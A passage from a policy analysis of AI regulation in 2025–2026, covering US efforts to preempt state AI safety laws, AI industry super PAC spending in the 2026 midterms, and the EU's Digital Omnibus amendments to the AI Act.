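Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money because Senate rules allow only budget matters in this kind of bill. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects eleven statements from his supporters. Five criticize a "patchwork" of laws. Only the statement from the conservative group Club for Growth names any states, California and Colorado, and none of the eleven names a specific law.

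The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted there was much of a problem to solve. It found that no single state was about to set national policy, and that other states had so far declined to copy Colorado. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce made a better argument, that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. But the EU had first passed a law covering all its members, whereas the moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting a federal law in their place.

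Opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. She said the bill would make states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving their share of $42 billion for broadband. Cruz's side described the condition as part of an optional $500 million programme.

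Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the ELVIS Act, her state's law against AI copies of artists' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for children's safety and personal likeness. But EPIC (2025) pointed out that the exceptions protected only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which left it unclear whether they covered the ELVIS Act. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She told the Senate that Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

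The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal. Most Republicans would probably have accepted the compromise if Blackburn had kept supporting it, since Trump called it "a terrific agreement". Once she withdrew her support, they had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that would fail.

The moratorium was too broad. Its opponents in the Senate defended children, artists, and laws against robocalls and deepfakes, and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. At the time, California had not passed SB 53, and Governor Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act. A ban covering only laws on frontier AI would have threatened far fewer people and might well have passed.

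### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defence bill. The Daily Signal reported that Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had circulated language overriding state AI laws. *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (The Washington Stand, 2025) quotes a social media post in which Trump supported them, complained of overregulation and said some states were trying to put "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI models. The DEI complaint fits Colorado's Act much better than California's SB 53, which had passed two months earlier and does not mention discrimination.

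California was nonetheless a target. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, had chaired the September hearing, titled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In his opening statement, he called his home state "part of the problem" and cited about a thousand state bills, but did not name a California AI law he objected to.

The attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill lasted about two weeks. On 2 December Scalise said that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), and the final text left it out. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the failure to the lack of a meaningful federal standard, which had also caused an uproar in the summer.

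### The December 2025 order

Trump had meanwhile prepared to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked in November. The draft, quoted in *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*, called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and said it was based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. It blamed the California and Colorado laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", which was David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. It also cited over 1,000 state bills.

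The White House drafters grouped SB 53 with Colorado's Act, even though SB 53 was the narrow replacement for SB 1047. This is some evidence against the view that careful drafting prevents a backlash.

Trump signed a milder order on 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It omits the bill count and the passage on SB 53, and names only Colorado's law, which it accuses of possibly forcing AI models to produce false results. Trump instructed:

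- the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states leftover broadband money;
- other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones;
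- the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers;
- his advisers to write a preemption bill for Congress.

The threat to states' broadband money was serious. States expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*.

The planned bill could not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) attributes these exemptions, which were not in the leaked draft, to intense pressure from Republican states such as Florida. Frontier safety laws got no exemption, and two of the instructions seem aimed at them. One required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First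 Amendment. The other concerned a national disclosure standard that would replace the main duties in SB 53.

A president cannot void a state law by order, so the administration relied on courts, agencies and money. The task force's best-known case is the suit over Colorado's Act, but the state replaced the Act before any judge ruled on it. In July 2026, seven weeks after Colorado repealed the Act, the FTC proposed a statement under which federal law would override similar state laws wherever they conflicted with it. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

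### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. A year earlier, Trahan had accused the moratorium's supporters of giving technology companies "blanket immunity". She said the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had motivated her to back the new draft.

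The bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office listed the laws it expected the draft to override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They included a California law on disclosing training data, part of another on labelling AI content, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the office said Congress would "federalize". The office treated the frontier laws as templates for national law rather than as mistakes. Colorado's law was not among the listed laws that Roll Call named.

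Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a lot in return for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. It copied some of SB 53's transparency duties almost word for word, but also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety plans. Bullock illustrates the need for such standards with xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory plan that California can't realistically force it to improve. The draft also gave CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate.

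Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of how courts would probably read the words "specifically regulating". No earlier preemption law uses that phrase. Under similar wording, judges have looked at a state law's practical effect rather than its stated subject. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children could count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement law and a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

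He worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grew and stricter rules became politically possible. The override would expire after three years, which is a long time in AI. He also feared that Congress would leave the 2026 framework in place indefinitely, because it finds passing AI laws much harder than states do.

The draft lost potential allies because of its preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. Bullock believed most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. Preemption may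 therefore have delayed a federal safety law stronger than anything the states had passed. But industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for minors. This removed most of the conflicts that had defeated earlier attempts, but it left frontier safety laws as almost the only target. These laws were easier to give up in negotiations because they protect everyone a little and have no organised constituency like parents or musicians. The states would have got federal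 versions of the same duties in exchange, though. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September House committees had approved eleven AI bills since the start of the summer, including one with transparency, reporting and audit duties, but none had reached the House floor.

### Effects on the states

The threats worked best on Republican legislators. The campaign's clearest direct effect was in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Trump officials pressed Republicans to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills. Some legislators elsewhere may have decided not to introduce a bill, but nobody has counted them.

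States run by Democrats mostly kept passing AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the moratorium failed, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. She insisted on weakening it, but fear of Washington was probably not her main reason, because she replaced its text with that of SB 53, which the leaked draft had attacked. Illinois passed compulsory audits in 2026 while Congress was considering whether to override them. A bipartisan group of state legislators, whose members had worked on bills like Colorado's, said the moratorium had "further united us".

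The evidence for a spillover from badly designed state laws is therefore mixed. Colorado's Act gave the campaign its favourite example and a sympathetic Democratic governor. But Frazier and Thierer trace the idea of a moratorium to a think-tank report from May 2024, the month Polis signed the Act and before any company had complied with a broad state AI law. Removing any one of the 1,000 bills would not have answered the complaint about their number. The attack on SB 53 suggests that some of the campaign's leaders objected to state safety rules of any kind.

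### The federal bills of late 2026

On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place, an approach her office called "floor preemption". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats had just won control of the House from January 2027, so they had less need for a deal on Republican terms, even though the super PACs that want a single national rule were still active.

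Two more proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three and finds that none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
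|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |

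The most ambitious proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump could also veto them. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of broad preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", and it is one compared with the 2025 moratorium. But a federal floor still leaves room for lawsuits over whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. Illinois, for example, requires annual audits of whether a company follows its own plan. If a federal audit examined whether the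 plan was adequate but took place less often, a developer could argue that the Illinois rule was weaker and no longer applied.

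## Industry election spending and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The founders promised to oppose AI policies they disliked and the politicians who supported them. This comes much closer to a backlash than the opposition to SB 1047, most of which was lobbying against a single bill, because the network could spend money against any legislator over any bill.

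### The crypto industry's method

The founders borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $135 million with its affiliates in the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. A person familiar with Fairshake said it would help politicians who favoured crypto, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Its television advertisements called her a bully and never mentioned cryptocurrency, according to a *New Yorker* article republished by Coinlive, and she finished third in the primary with 15 per cent of the vote. The spending could put pressure on other politicians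 even if voters did not care about crypto, because those politicians only had to know who had paid for the advertisements and why.

No super PAC can afford to spend heavily against opponents in hundreds of districts. Fairshake made examples of a few and gave smaller sums to many candidates who were likely to win anyway, which earned their goodwill and gave it a high success rate. Its targets included Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, who lost his seat in 2024. That year Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

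### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future said in its launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that donors had committed more than $100 million. They included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain AI superiority, along with "those who support that agenda". Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who was also Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. The network has a separate arm for each party.

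The group told CNBC it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the total at more than $75 million in June 2026. The higher figure probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. The arm does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated the group could not spend this money on elections, although a restricted gift can free other money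 for campaigning. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future wants one national framework but accepts New York's final RAISE Act. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

### What prompted the founders

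If SB 1047 or the RAISE Act led these donors to organise, Leading the Future is a lasting downside of those bills. But the group's launch statement named no law. Vlasto and Moffatt said only that they were opposing "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

Some evidence links this spending to SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill, and Conway reportedly lobbied against it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) dates the AI companies' interest in elections to the fight over the bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation. Without that work, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

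The RAISE Act may also have contributed. The group planned to start work in New York and California, which both had frontier AI bills pending, but also in Illinois and Ohio.

The timing suggests two other causes. Fairshake had just shown that the method could work, and Chris Lehane, who had directed much of Coinbase's political work, joined early talks about an AI version after he moved to OpenAI. The Senate had then removed the moratorium that both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported, which left the industry without a quick way to override state laws.

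State safety bills as a group were very probably a cause of the spending, since without them there would have been no patchwork to object to. The breadth of SB 1047 is much less likely to have been necessary, because the founders went ahead in August 2025, when the pending California bill was the narrow SB 53.

### The race in New York's 12th District

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first major target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores had entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in central Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee nearly always wins. The group said it would stop him because of his work on the bill, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

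CNBC attributes the campaign largely to Bores's support for a stronger version of the Act than the one that became law. This modestly supports the view that a rule's design affects the opposition, because Leading the Future accepted the Act once Hochul had weakened it. But the group kept spending against Bores until the primary in June, even though Hochul had secured the weaker text in December.

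Published accounts agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but they differ on how much others spent to support him. Politico counts more than $18 million from all the groups on his side, and Rogelberg counts $19 million. Public First supplied most of it. Its share was about $12 million according to Politico and about $15 million according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The best estimate is about $13 million, because Sledge, working from federal records, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. The rest came from groups such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. (A figure of $15 million for both sides together comes from the day before the primary, when the filings were incomplete.)

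Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him, and he still lost. Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent on the race, so the attacks probably did not decide the result.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. Calvin told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the reaction to the attacks brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin advocates AI regulation, but Michigan Public also reported before the vote that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.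 Nobody can say how much of the effect came from the attacks themselves and how much from the roughly $18 million they provoked others to spend.

The result also gave the industry little of what it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

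Leading the Future's statement that night did not mention Bores. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a strategic victory, to which Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich has a point, since Public First wanted to put a well-known champion of AI regulation in Congress and failed. But Leading the Future's campaign was meant to intimidate other politicians, and it probably did not leave them more afraid than before.

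### The November results

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 election cycle. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

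Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race, supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts the sum at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table shows AI groups' spending in the competitive races that White listed as decided by the morning after the election.

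| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from the same group | Collins lost |
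| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 to help Ashley Hinson (Republican), from the same group | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), from AI groups including Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
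| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |

Seven of the eight Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, including one backed by Public First. Both Democrats who benefited from AI groups' spending in November won. The results follow party much more closely than AI policy.

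That is what one would expect in a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted a little over four percentage points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Graham might well have lost even without AI industry money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is an overstatement. The industry's money could not overcome a national swing, but that is not evidence that voters were punishing candidates for opposing AI rules.

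A Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculates that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones. Of the 26 candidates Leading the Future supported in primaries decided by early July, 25 won. But Kovacevich told Rogelberg that in most races AI super PACs support the incumbent, who usually wins anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

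### Data centres and public opinion

Voters expressed their views more directly in 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They favoured restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. People worried about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the sites use.

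These votes are better evidence of how voters view AI than the Senate races, because nobody was choosing between parties. They took place where data centres were already controversial, but opposition in Ohio extended well beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Several winning Democrats had campaigned on data centres. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that in Texas, James Talarico, who won the Senate race, promised to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", although crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him.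 Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. It probably did help, but the party had such a strong year that it is hard to tell how much.

National polls show that people are uneasy about AI but do not treat it as a priority. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but ranked 29th. Neither result measures support for a particular law, and a voter who worries about jobs or electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a developer should test if its models could help someone make biological weapons. Polls on regulation itself, such as the SB 1047 poll whose wording both sides accepted, have found clear majorities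 in favour.

By 2026 there were two opposing backlashes. A small number of very rich donors fought regulation, as the theory of concentrated costs predicts, while the popular backlash was against AI itself, or at least against its data centers and its effect on jobs. There is no sign in the election results that SB 1047 or Colorado's Act had turned ordinary voters against safety rules. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement warning that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit", and the Republican it supported lost. This is weak evidence, because the race drew only $81,000 of AI money, but it does not point to a public revolt against regulation.

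The popular backlash does not necessarily help frontier safety either. A ban on data centres in Piqua does not make models safer, and developers can build elsewhere. But the backlash does make it easier for politicians to criticise the industry, and a legislator who wants to write an AI safety law can now expect a more sympathetic audience than in 2024.

### What remains of the threat

The spending against Bores mattered mainly as a warning to other candidates. White told Michigan Public before the primary that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". That threat is now weaker, because Leading the Future's best-known victory put another supporter of AI rules in line for the seat, it lost the November contest it spent the most on, and it had just over $20 million left.

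Legislators who support safety rules can also expect money from groups that favour those rules. Public First spent $3.5 million on Scott Wiener's campaign for Pelosi's House seat; Wiener wrote SB 1047. It also spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, who became the only Republican sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race while openly criticising the AI super PACs.

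The industry is less united than it was in 2025. OpenAI now supports mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, and Carson says pressure from Public First's super PACs pushed the company to distance itself from Leading the Future. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and alarm over Mythos Preview could explain OpenAI's shift at least as well.

Leading the Future's spending probably still has some deterrent effect. Its donors can easily replace the money, and a politician considering a frontier safety bill still has to weigh a possible $8 million in attack advertisements against an issue that ranks 29th with voters. The risk is greatest for state legislators, who write most AI safety laws and run in much cheaper races. Bores had a national profile and wealthy supporters who defended him, which an obscure legislator in a small state might lack. If that legislator decides not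 to introduce a bill, no election result will show it.

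## The EU AI Act and the 2025–2026 simplification

American legislators covered biased hiring software and catastrophic risk in separate laws, so Colorado could repeal its AI Act without touching California's SB 53. The European Union covered both subjects, and several others, in a single law, the EU AI Act. If anger at a broad rule spreads easily to a better-aimed one, it should have done so in the EU, because anyone who got the Act reopened over one part could try to rewrite the rest.

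### What the 2024 Act contains

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. They apply to companies anywhere that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there.

| Part | What it covers | Main duties | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Uses that legislators considered unacceptable, such as social scoring | Do not sell or use such systems | February 2025 |
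| General-purpose models | Models that companies can adapt to many tasks | Disclose how the model was built and what copyrighted material it learned from; developers of the most powerful models must also find and reduce "systemic" risks | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and label its output | August 2026 |
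| High-risk systems | Sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing, and safety parts of products such as toys and medical devices | Manage risks, check data, keep records and provide for human oversight | August 2026, or August 2027 for products |

Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3 per cent for most other violations, according to EU Reporter.

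The EU Act's high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants, which Colorado's Act also covers, and components that stop lifts from falling, but it has little to do with catastrophe.

Only the Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models deal mainly with catastrophic risk. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which Yoshua Bengio helped to draft, explains how developers can comply.

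The rules on models caused one of the hardest fights before the Act passed, when France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation instead of binding duties. After it passed, most complaints were about the high-risk rules, which affect far more companies.

### From the Draghi report to "stop the clock"

In September 2024, *The future of European competitiveness* lent authority to the argument that the Act would hold Europe back. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote the report for the European Commission. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) noted that his sharpest criticism of regulation was of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* quotes his count of around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators in digital networks.

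Draghi's example of overcautious law was the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, which he said some leading models already exceeded. This is an odd objection, since the threshold was meant to cover leading models. His investment figures were more worrying, with American companies receiving 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6 per cent. But he published them before any of the Act's duties applied, so the Act can explain little of the gap.

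Large American technology companies did most of the lobbying against the Act until mid-2025, according to heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published their letter. A few signatories, such as Mistral, build general-purpose models, but most only use AI, including Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker.

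The signatories wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose models as well as the high-risk rules. The general-purpose duties were due to start within a month, and the code of practice explaining them had not yet appeared.

Some governments were sympathetic. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Poland's draft proposals included a possible "stop the clock" law, like one the EU had already used to delay its sustainability rules. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if companies lacked the tools to comply in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission still would not offer a general grace period after the letter.

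The code came out later in July, and the duties on models began on time in August. Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Mistral, whose chief executive had just signed the letter asking for a delay. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused, saying the rules stifled innovation.

By September, Draghi's complaint had shifted to the high-risk rules, which he wanted the Commission to pause until it better understood their drawbacks. In a speech reproduced as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025), he said that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice had clarified what companies had to do. He cited research showing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 per cent compared with American ones, but gave no figure for the AI Act, which he called a source of uncertainty. *Draghi joins calls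 to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) described a growing movement for delay.

### A liability law dropped, and pressure from Washington

The clearest loss outside the Act came before the letter, in February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Its withdrawal could be spillover from the backlash against the AI Act, since it was a separate rule and the campaign for competitiveness was gaining strength at the time. But the EU had passed a new law on defective products in 2024 that covers software, so a second liability law had become less urgent.

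Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected AI liability, and other members proposed adding liability rules to the Act itself, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The Commission announced the withdrawal the same day JD Vance gave his speech in Paris, so the speech cannot have caused it. But American pressure was real. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how Washington came to see the EU as a hostile regulator that singled out American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration had treated enforcement of the EU's digital markets rules as an attack on American business and might see the AI Act the same way.

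The push for simpler rules began before Trump returned to office. A Council statement on the amended law, republished in *Artificial Intelligence* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the push to a request from European leaders in October 2024 and their call that November for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The AI Act was one of many targets, much as the FTC was one of many agencies that faced deregulation under Reagan.

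### The Digital Omnibus and its promised savings

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It proposed changes to data and cybersecurity rules at the same time. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the whole digital package, of which the AI changes are only a part, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so the average saving would be at most about €170, although some companies would save far more. The Commission also advertised savings of €150 billion a year from digital "business wallets" for official documents, which are unrelated to the AI Act. That figure assumes that every company adopts a wallet, according to the Commission's *Digital package*.

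These figures are forecasts, like the cost claims about SB 1047 and Colorado's Act. Companies did not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody could measure the savings from delaying them. The headline figure also counts only administrative costs to business. A full account would subtract any harm that the delayed rules would have prevented.

### What the final law changed

The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The table draws mainly on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Cooley.

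| Subject | 2024 Act | After the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act and the machinery law both applied | Mainly the machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, without guaranteeing any level |
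| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | Bans on AI systems that generate them, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body | Supervised models, and systems whose maker also built the model | Also supervises systems from the same corporate group and those in very large online platforms, with some exceptions |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change to either |

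Smaller companies got simpler paperwork, lighter quality management duties and lower caps on fines. Some of this relief was previously available only to firms within the EU's ordinary limit for small and medium-sized businesses. It now extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

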